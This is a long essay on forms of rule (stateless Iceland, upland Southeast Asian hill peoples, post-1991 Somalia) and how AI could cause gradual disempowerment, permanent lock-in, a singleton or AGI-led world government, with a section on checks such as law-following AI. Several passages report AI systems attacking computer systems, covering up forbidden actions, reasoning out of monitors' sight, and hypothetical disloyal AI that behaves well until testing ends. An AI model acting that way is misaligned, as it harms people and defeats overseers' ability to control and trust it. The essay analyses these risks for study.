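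The system lasted more than three centuries, far longer than most regimes in modern data. It failed much as Nozick's argument would suggest. Because chieftaincies were for sale, a few families collected most of them. A church tax introduced in the 1090s also gave church owners an income that did not depend on keeping followers happy. By the 1220s the leading families were fighting a civil war, and King Haakon of Norway recruited several of their leaders into his service. Icelanders, worn down by the fighting, agreed to pay him taxes in return for peace.

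### Hill peoples who kept away from states

The political scientist James Scott described a much larger stateless population in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). About 100 million people live in the highlands from Vietnam to northeastern India, and until around 1950 most people there lived beyond the control of any state. Scott argued that many of them descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. Scholars had usually treated them as remnants of an earlier way of life.

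Scott thought their farming helped them stay free. Wet rice ripens all at once in a fixed field, where a tax collector can see and seize it. Root crops can stay in the ground for months, and an army that wants them has to dig them up. Families who cleared a new plot every few years were also hard to count. Scott suggested that even their lack of writing and permanent chiefs may have been partly deliberate, since a king can more easily control people who already have a leader.

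The historian Victor Lieberman objected that soil, slope and climate explain much of this way of life, whether or not anyone was escaping. This dispute over motives matters less for how long these societies lasted, because mountains protected them either way. Scott ended his account around 1950 because roads, aircraft and telephones then let governments reach the hills.

### Somalia after 1991

Somalia lost its government in January 1991, when rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre and none of them managed to replace him. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compared the last years under Barre with 2000 to 2005, using all 18 measures of development for which data were available. It found that 14 had improved, two had worsened and one had not changed, while the change in income was unclear.

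| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Income per person (adjusted for prices) | $836 | $600 |

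Leeson argues that the income figure for the Barre years is too high, because managers exaggerated output and foreign aid came to more than half of national income. Aid also paid for nearly all schooling. He attributes the improvements to the end of a government that had seized land, printed money and killed its critics. The recorded cattle trade with Kenya, for example, was worth 143 percent more in 2000 than in 1991. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh also found that Somalia's economy improved relative to other African countries while the country had no state.

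The comparison makes statelessness look better than it was in some ways. It leaves out the war and famine that killed about 300,000 people soon after the collapse. It includes Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions with weak governments of their own. One of the 14 improvements is almost certainly an error, since the reported share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, far below the rate in any rich country. Leeson also warns that money from Somalis abroad may explain part of the progress.

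Leeson's comparison with neighbouring countries is also less favourable to Somalia than he suggests. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy and infant mortality. But in Ethiopia, which had a government throughout, life expectancy rose by 9 percent against Somalia's 5, and infant mortality fell by 29 percent against 24. The data support his narrower claim that having no government can be better than having a very bad one, but they do not show that Somalia did better than it would have under an ordinary government.

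Outsiders also intervened in Somalia. Ethiopian troops invaded in late 2006 with American support, which led to 10,000 civilian deaths and a million refugees, according to Reason's *Somalia Lived While Its Government Died*. A new federal government took office with foreign backing in 2012. Skaperdas (2014), reviewing Leeson's later book in *Peter T. Leeson, Anarchy unbound*, points out that almost 2.5 million of about 10 million Somalis were by then refugees or displaced within the country, and that Somali pirates had disrupted world shipping. He thinks foreign governments prefer a single authority they can deal with and hold to account.

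### What stateless societies needed

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in the Cato Unbound debate that agreements without a state to enforce them work only on a small scale. People keep such agreements because they will meet again and because others will hear if they cheat. Both reasons weaken among millions of strangers. He also pointed out that no society has become prosperous without a state. Leeson replied that international trade flourishes with no world government, and that traders voluntarily obey about 90 percent of the largest arbitration body's rulings. Rodrik thinks national courts back many of those rulings, so traders may obey partly because they expect a court to make them.

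Being able to leave also protected people from whoever was strongest nearby. Icelandic farmers could change chieftains, hill families could move to another valley, and Somali herders could take their wealth, which was livestock, across a border. People who couldn't leave sometimes made themselves not worth robbing. Leeson describes producers in nineteenth-century Angola who kept no goods in stock when armed traders came to plunder. The traders had to pay in advance and return later for the goods, which gave them a reason to keep the producers alive. This worked only because the producers owned little that anyone could take, so a rich society cannot copy it.

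Stateless societies also needed distance from states. Skaperdas argues that self-governing communities tend to be small, because in large ones too many people leave the work to others, and that small communities lose to organised men with guns. An ocean or a mountain range could delay that defeat for centuries. Neighbouring states have usually helped end statelessness, as when Norway absorbed Iceland, modern states moved into the hills, and foreign armies entered Somalia.

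### Rule by Nobody

In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) proposed adding bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody", to the old list of rule by one, the few and the many. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical form, because no one can be asked to answer for it. In her essay in The New York Review of Books, she called it "a tyranny without a tyrant". She expected it to make violence more attractive, since people would have nobody to argue with.

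Computers can already produce something like this. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then lost his job appeared to have earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had honestly claimed unemployment benefit. The system then sent him a bill, and he had to prove it wrong. The government unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people in this way.

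People who phoned to complain often reached staff who could neither explain the debt nor cancel it. But in 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and officials by name, so the scheme was not rule by Nobody in Arendt's full sense. The commission could name them because people had chosen the averaging rule and left records of the decision. An AI system that learns its own rule from past cases leaves no such record. If other AI systems had also drafted the policy and answered the complaints, the commission might have found only an official who had approved buying them.

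### How a whole society could stop responding to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could spread beyond government without a coup or an AI rebellion. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. People influence these institutions partly through votes and consumer boycotts, but also just by working in them, and AI could take over that work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the result as an unintentional risk with many contributors and no single triggering event.

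Wages let people buy what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, American workers had received about 60 percent of national output for a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of it. If AI does the work, people have less to spend, and firms have more reason to serve other customers, including companies that AI runs. This can happen without managers intending it, because a firm that has people check each decision is slower than one that doesn't, so it loses business. Workers and employers also stop paying for training in jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines harder to do without.

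Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that beliefs and customs need people to hold them, so a belief that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

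With AI, a state would need fewer taxpayers (the problem Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse) and fewer soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The law could eventually become too complicated for citizens to use without AI systems of their own.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income, it protects people financially, but they then rely on a state that no longer depends on them. If it restricts AI propaganda to protect culture, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more power over the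 state would guard against that, but it would also give any influence AI had on public opinion more effect on what the state does.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while this happened and lose only their influence. They compare this to some Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art than ever but have little say in the countries around them. In the worse case, AI-run firms would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

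### Would people let it happen?

Although new technology has usually made people better off, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Their argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything, since some workers would keep their bargaining power if even a few essential jobs still needed people.

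Another objection is that people would notice, and they might have decades to do so. In an invented example, firms that leave every decision to AI start with 1 percent of a market and grow by 10 percent a year, while firms with human checks grow by 3 percent. The AI-run firms would take about 70 years to reach half the market, or about 20 if they grew by 30 percent a year. Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing is not enough, because a firm or country that holds back alone falls behind. They also say that making each AI system obedient would not solve the problem, since every system could do as its user asked while society drifted. Obedient AI might still help people see the drift and negotiate limits on it.

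*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment, for example, could cause unrest or a slump that stopped investment in AI long before machines ran everything. An interruption might only postpone the problem, though, unless people used the time to change the rules.

The owners of AI systems might also keep control, which would be rule by a few. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that owners who insisted on supervision would lose to those who didn't. This argument is convincing where many rivals compete, but a monopoly or an unchallenged government could move more slowly and keep people in charge. Competition between AI developers therefore makes rule by a few less likely but increases the pressure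 that could lead to rule by none.

### Should AI rule count as one, few or none?

Suppose AI systems ran a country's ministries, courts, companies and army. To classify its government, it would be more useful to know whether the systems share goals and whether any human can overrule them than to know how many systems there are. A million copies of one model with one goal would act more like a single ruler than like a million.

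*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes whoever sets the goals, whether one mind or a group, from the means used to reach them. By this definition, AI that pursues goals people have set and can change is not a ruler, however much of the government's work it does.

| Can any human overrule the systems? | Do the systems share goals? | Who rules |
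| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes or no | Whoever can overrule them: one person, a few people or all citizens |
| No | Yes | One, even if it runs as millions of copies |
| No | No, but a few of them settle matters between themselves | A few |
| No | No, and none can steer the outcome | None |

Gradual disempowerment could end in rule by no one. Chin and colleagues support this possibility by arguing that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If AI disrupted the food supply or made public debate useless, people would be less able to get what they wanted, even if no AI had any particular goal.

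It may be hard to tell which row a country is in. A minister might have the legal right to reverse any decision but need one AI system to explain it and another to check the explanation. If he never reverses one, the decisions may be very good, or he may be unable to judge them. Only an order that conflicted with the system's goals would show who was in charge, much as the coup of 1953 showed how much power the Shah of Iran's title gave him.

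The answer can also differ from one subject to another. Chin and colleagues point out that people may lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, citizens might still decide whether to allow abortion while no one decided where investment went. A country could also move from one row to another. If a few AI systems shared power, for instance, they would face the rivalry that Darius thought always ends with one ruler.

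### Could AI make statelessness workable?

AI might also remove one of the reasons people have needed governments. Rodrik's objection to anarchy was about scale, and the number of pairs of people who might deal with one another does grow much faster than the population. A village of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs, so most villagers will know who cheats. Iceland's 60,000 people formed about 1.8 billion. Rodrik quotes the economist Avinash Dixit, who explains that personal networks are easy to start but harder to extend with each new member, while a legal system is hard to set up but makes it easy to deal with strangers.

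AI agents could make it easy to deal with strangers even without a legal system. An agent could check a stranger's record with thousands of earlier partners, negotiate a contract in seconds and hold the payment until the goods arrived. An AI arbitrator could settle disputes too small for any court. But strangers could also use AI to fake a good record. Leeson describes traders in precolonial Africa who showed they were honest by adopting the customs of the people they wanted to trade with, which took too much effort to be worthwhile for a cheat. Such signals stop working once machines can imitate them with almost no effort.

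Even if bargaining costs little, something else must first settle who owns what. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would reach an efficient agreement about smoke, whichever side had the legal right. But one of them must have that right, and something must protect it. Otherwise, the stronger side can demand payment for leaving the weaker one alone, like the boy at the baseball stadium.

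Automated guards could supply the protection, but they would also strengthen Nozick's argument. By the formula in Myerson's model of battles between captains, an agency with twice as many fighters as its rival wins about 74 percent of the time, so clients have good reason to join the larger one. Agencies that use human guards grow slowly because they must hire and train them. An agency with the best AI could copy it for every new client, limited only by the number of machines available to run it.

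A dominant agency might still fail to become a state if attack stayed much harder than defence, or if clients could easily leave. Money and software can cross a border in seconds, which would limit extortion in the way Benson describes. But data centres and power stations can't move, so whoever held the land under them could tax them as kings once taxed rice fields. The smaller agencies could also combine against the largest. By the same formula, an agency with 40 percent of the fighters would lose about 65 percent of its battles against the others combined. But the smaller agencies would need a way to share the costs and punish members who changed sides. If they set up a permanent court and a common force to do this, they would have built most of a state.

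## Could AI make one form permanent?

Medieval Iceland lasted more than three centuries without a state, and the nobles of Venice governed for five. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A half-life of a million years would be about 31,000 times the 32 years that Márquez estimated for hereditary monarchies.

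A half-life of 32 years means a risk of collapse of about 2.1 percent a year, while a half-life of a million years means a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Small risks from separate causes roughly add up, so a regime has to remove nearly all of them to last that long. If four causes each bring a 0.5 percent risk of collapse a year, removing three of them completely only raises the half-life from 34 years to 138.

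Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society, such as who rules, has become very likely to last for a very long time. The feature could be good or bad, and lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. Human extinction and a democracy that nobody could overthrow would both count.

### Why governments have fallen so far

Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of instability in past states and explain how each might disappear.

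| Source of instability | Example | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | One authority over the whole world |
| Ageing and death | Deng Xiaoping changed China's course after Mao died | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that do not die |
| Social and technological change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A point where no major inventions remain, or a lead so large that no invention could help a rival catch up |
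| Internal revolt | Soldiers stage a coup, or let one succeed | AI soldiers and officials, backed by overwhelming force |

Foreigners can change a state without invading it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Longer lives would matter most to a ruler who had already automated his army and police. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both can be right, because most dictators lose power before age can kill them. For example, a ruler with a 7 percent chance of being ousted each year and a 3 percent chance of dying would last about 10 years on average, and curing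 ageing would add only about four. If an automated army and police made him impossible to oust, he would last about 33 years, and curing ageing would then remove the only remaining limit on his rule.

### How an institution could keep its goals

To last, an institution first needs an accurate record of what its founders wanted. Written records leave too much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, for example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later officials could start it up whenever they were unsure how to apply the founders' goals. If engineers learned to copy human brains into software, the founders could leave copies of themselves.

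Digital error correction would protect these records from small hardware faults. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 is wrong less than once in two billion times. Running each step of a calculation on several machines protects it in the same way. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many per step as one with a million. If the copies were kept far apart, some would survive an earthquake or a fire.

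Perfect storage does not keep AI staff loyal, because they have to learn about the world, and what they learn might change their goals. The institution could deal with this by often resetting them to a thoroughly tested state. Suppose an AI official has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming disloyal each day. Without resets, it has about a 67 percent chance of becoming disloyal within 30 years. If the institution resets its officials every day, only about one in 10,000 is disloyal at any time.

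Some jobs need more experience than a daily reset allows. An AI working as an engineer might have to spend months on a design, so copies of it that had learned less would check its work and approve each new idea. They might not follow every detail, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

For major decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original system, present the arguments to each in a different order and follow the majority. This would cancel out random drift, but it would not help if an argument misled every copy, just as 101 voters who all follow one adviser judge no better than a single voter. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from any such argument. It could even stop all philosophy, or all technological progress, to avoid questions that its founders had not considered.

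The institution would also have to deal with people who opposed it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has no military or economic rival, and argue that it could then afford to have an AI system watch every person on Earth. In 2022, renting eight AI chips with roughly the combined computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person all year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost around six times the world's yearly output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Two decades at the slower rate would cut the cost to about a sixth of present world output, and one decade at the faster rate would cut it to about 2 percent.

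They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely. It would mainly have to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or settling space outside its control. They are less sure that this holds for hacking, because one attack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

Natural disasters also matter over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that nature has about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If that were the only risk, civilisation would have a half-life of about 690,000 years. They expect AI to survive natural disasters better than people would, since diseases cannot infect it and it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun.

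### Is lock-in likely as well as feasible?

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it did not meet a powerful alien civilisation. They are more certain that computers could store AI systems' goals than that the systems would keep them.

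Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution that they could not change later. But leaders might start with more modest aims. If AI greatly speeds up research and politics, decades of wars and power struggles could happen within a few years, so rulers might want far more stability just to survive to old age. Once they had achieved that, making it last a few more centuries might take little extra effort. They could keep adding stability in this way without ever deciding to make their rule permanent.

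Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powerful groups is a bigger obstacle than cost. AI might help, because rivals could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise. But they would need to trust the system and one another during the handover, when cheating would be most rewarding.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that, to become permanent, a totalitarian regime would have to control a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power, and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. A regime that eliminated only two of these three threats would still have an ordinary lifespan, as the example with four causes of collapse illustrates.

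### Which form would gain most?

AGI could interfere with every part of the process that Polybius blamed for the decay of governments. Rulers who did not age would need no heirs, a stored mind would not forget the tyranny the government's founders overthrew, and automated police could stop angry subjects from organising. An AI successor could come much closer than a human one to the "artificial eternity" that Hobbes wanted.

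| Form of rule | What AGI could remove | What could still end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Disloyal supporters and the problem of the heir | A foreign rival, or a change of mind by the ruler |
| A few | The lack of anyone to enforce their agreement | One member taking control of the shared AI systems |
| All | Soldiers and officials who would help a coup | A vote to abolish democracy, or an AI system that misinterprets the rules |
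| None | Very little, since nobody sets a goal for AI to protect | Anyone strong enough to impose order |

Rule by one would probably gain the most, because it depends most heavily on one person's life and on supporters who can betray the ruler. But a ruler who stays in power may not keep the same goals. Power might corrupt even a good ruler, as Otanes feared, and nobody could reset him as they could an AI official. If he ordered his machines to obey the values he held at 40, they might disobey him at 90 because his values had changed.

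AI would give a small ruling group a way to enforce agreements among its members. A system they designed together could do the job of Venice's Council of Ten without having ambitions of its own. The arrangement would fail if one member secretly gained control of the system, because the others would by then have no soldiers to send against him.

Ending generational change would help democracy less, because democracies adapt partly by replacing old voters with new ones. To become permanent, a democracy would have to preserve its procedures while letting people's opinions change. Rule by none could even become permanent by accident. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of groups that settle space in different directions and end up too far apart ever to coordinate.

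### Might democracy need some lock-in?

If a dictatorship could last forever and a democracy could not, even a very durable democracy would eventually be at risk. In Klimm's simulation, many countries remained democratic in the long run because autocracies could become democracies again. If that return became impossible and democracies kept his estimated half-life of 244 years, about 6 percent of the original democracies would be left after 976 years, and the rest would be permanent autocracies.

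Finnveden and colleagues therefore think that liberal democracy, too, may need some lock-in to survive. They suggest an institution that could be changed only in a few approved ways, such as through voting and moral reflection. For instance, AI systems might prevent coups, count votes and carry out whatever policies the voters chose. People could still reform the institution, but they could not overthrow it by force.

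Such an institution would remove the threat of rebellion that, in Przeworski's account, helps make election losers step down. Elections would then depend on machines that enforced the result against whoever was in power. These machines would also need a definition of an election. Voters might want to lower the voting age, give votes to digital minds or suspend elections during an emergency, and some system would have to decide which of these changes were still democratic. Whoever controlled that decision would be close to sovereign in Bodin's sense, because they would have the final word on the rules.

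The more freedom voters had to change the rules, the more easily they could vote to end democracy. If they could change nothing important, they would live under the decisions of an earlier generation. Slavery was legal in several early democracies, so a society that had used this technology in 1800 might have made slavery permanent.

### One authority for the whole world

It is hard to lock in one country's government while other countries can still interfere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with no outside rival a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders.

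A singleton could belong to any of the classes that have an identifiable ruler. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also become a singleton if enough people followed it and treated other followers better than outsiders, which would give everyone else a reason to join. A singleton would not have to run daily life. For example, a machine might only keep the peace and leave people otherwise free.

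A singleton could solve problems that separate powers cannot, such as an arms race or a scramble for space in which settlers use up resources that everyone might have shared. But Bostrom points out that it would also remove several ways in which bad governments now fail or improve. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, and its people may emigrate or demand what they see elsewhere. Other states may invade it or pass on new technology. None of this can happen without other countries. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders for this reason, though it could later decide to stop doing so.

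Caplan applies a similar argument to totalitarian states in *The Totalitarian Threat*. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Hitler's lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader still believes in the system. But in his view, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, and what they learn can destroy that belief. He concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

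Caplan's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In a 2009 post for Econlib, he argues that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Soviet communism could have continued indefinitely if Gorbachev had not tried to reform it. North Korea offers some support for this. One family has ruled it since 1948 while keeping most people ignorant of life abroad, though this has left the country far behind South Korea. But the claim about the Soviet Union can't be tested, and a government that refused to reform might have faced a worse economic crisis or a coup a few years later.

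Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He called this a guess. He also warned that people who want world government as protection against other disasters could make lasting totalitarianism more likely.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, has published a related argument that people now escape bad policies by moving to another country, but nobody could leave a world government. Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post, replied that a world ruler would lose the excuse of a foreign enemy, which dictators often use to demand more power. Losing that excuse would matter to a ruler who needed public support, but a ruler with automated police could do without it.

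### If the first AGI project became a government

World government might also arrive without a treaty or a war. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill considers how the first organisation to build AGI could come to govern the world even if nobody had planned it. The organisation would decide whom its AI systems obeyed, and by default that would probably be its own board. If AGI then improved itself quickly enough to become superintelligent, the organisation might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country before anyone could respond. It could then decide whether to share its power.

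This depends on very fast, concentrated progress, which MacAskill thinks is possible but far from certain. He considers a private company the least likely to govern the world, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A single country's project would not face that limit, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got access. A group of countries that included all the main chip suppliers would be harder to stop.

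If such a project might become a world government, MacAskill thinks its design should reflect that from the start. He prefers a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, so that if one member turned authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. He would not include every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

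MacAskill would give each member a fixed share of votes weighted by size. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. If votes were instead allocated per person, a country could take control by rapidly creating digital citizens or using artificial wombs. Because fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed, he would make the whole arrangement temporary, with a date for renegotiation. He would also promise other countries large benefits and respect for their sovereignty.

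He argues that most of the gain comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to everyone on Earth adds about two more at most. This way of counting understates the importance of the excluded people, who could number more than seven billion. The form of rule would also depend on who counts as a member, as it did with citizenship in Athens. The coalition might be rule by all for its own citizens and rule by a few for everyone else.

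The renegotiation is another weak point. By the time it was due, the members could control the world's most powerful army and might prefer the existing terms. MacAskill holds these views only weakly and says they leave out other considerations, such as whether a multilateral project would be safer or slower.

### Competition could continue

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says this idea, called lock-in, is one of the least developed parts of his argument. He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as sources of instability, but he is much less sure about competition between societies, in which even a government with full control of its own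 people can be attacked by another.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why such competition might end. The first developer of very advanced AI could gain a lead equal to several centuries of research, the great powers could agree to divide up space, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, governments might keep changing, but the long-term result could still be predictable. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Karnofsky that competition would fill the world with beings that spent nearly all their time working, because they would outgrow any that worked less. Nobody would have chosen that future or be able to leave it, so it would resemble a permanent version of the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

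Karnofsky also imagines a world that stays unpredictable because people deliberately prevent both lock-in and unlimited competition. That arrangement would also need lasting protection. He says he is "far from confident" in this line of thought but thinks the possibility is serious enough to matter. Competition is probably the best reason to doubt that any one regime will last a million years, but it is less reassuring to people living under one that lasts a thousand.

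### Systems that learn may drift

Competition would threaten a regime from outside, but the values of its own AI staff might also change. People's values shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. Engineers might keep some of these causes out of an AI system, but the system would still need to learn, and its goals may rest on concepts that change as it does. For instance, a system built to protect "citizens" might later encounter digital copies of people. It would have to decide whether they count as citizens, and there may be no answer that the regime's founders would all have accepted.

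Recent experiments suggest that a model's values depend on more than the training meant to instil them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. This gives developers another way to shape a model, but it also means an institution could not tell what its AI staff valued just by checking the last stage of their training.

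Researchers are still working out how to measure such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical method to identify which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. Work like this could eventually help an institution detect drift early. Since researchers are only now developing these methods, they are probably far from being able to guarantee that a model's values will stay the same for a century.

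Resets would limit drift, but they would also limit what an institution could learn from experience. If it avoided every idea that might change its goals, it could miss a new danger. If it had rivals, it could also fall behind them, much as Caplan's totalitarian states do when they shut out the world. Lock-in by stagnation therefore works best for a singleton, which has no rivals and might accept the risk of missing a danger.

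### Does anyone know how to align AI reliably?

All of this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem by making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires an easier version of alignment than AI companies face. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing AI and spend as long as it liked on testing. Its AI would not need to share its goals exactly, because its founders might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to a long line of human heirs.

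Testing still has limits. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever something unprecedented happens and examining their internal workings for hidden plans.

Present methods fall well short of this. Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside AI models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that good behaviour learned in some situations may not carry over to others. He reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning may also be getting harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2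 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed recent break-ins by its models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both would be dangerous in an automated army. For instance, an AI soldier guarding the ruler's palace might attack officials it wrongly considered a threat.

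Other results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI improved behaviour in situations very different from the training material. Training on cases close to a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

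Researchers already knew how to measure those problems. A regime meant to last a million years would also have to avoid failures that nobody had thought to test for, and avoid them in almost every year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

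Finnveden and colleagues think that if people failed to solve alignment and kept building more numerous and more capable AI systems that they could not control, those systems would be more likely to end up ruling than to allow a return to ordinary politics. Unreliable AI protects people from a permanent dictator only if it is too unreliable to keep him in power but never takes power itself, perhaps because governments refuse to depend on it.

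Alignment could also be good enough for a long dictatorship but not a permanent one. If AI soldiers and officials reduced a regime's risk of ending to 0.1 percent a year, its half-life would be about 700 years. That is far short of a million years, but more than 20 times the half-life Márquez found for hereditary monarchies.

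## Which checks could stop power from concentrating, and what do they cost?

AI could help a ruler or small group gain lasting power mainly by removing people who might get in the way. Soldiers can disobey, rival institutions can resist, and journalists and voters can find out what their leaders are doing. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed replacements for these checks. Polybius's account of Rome suggests judging each proposal by whether it would let someone restrain a ruler rather than only complain. The Senate restrained a consul because it could cut off his army's grain.

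### Machines that refuse illegal orders

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down within hours. Several commanders refused orders that night, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's 2026 list of proposals, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. AI soldiers that simply obeyed their commander would have been more likely to keep the members out.

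One proposal is law-following AI, which means training government systems to obey the law rather than just the person giving instructions. This would still be necessary with better alignment, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants a coup.

Someone would have to decide which laws AI systems must follow, in which jobs, and how sure they must be that an order is illegal. The South Korean case shows how difficult this could be. The constitution allowed the president to declare martial law, but it required him to lift it if a majority of parliament asked, and it gave him no power to stop parliament from meeting. Soldiers had to apply these rules at night, without a court ruling. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office four months later. Forethought also suggests a narrower rule, that AI systems only have to refuse to help undermine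 the constitutional order, but deciding what counts as undermining it would still be hard.

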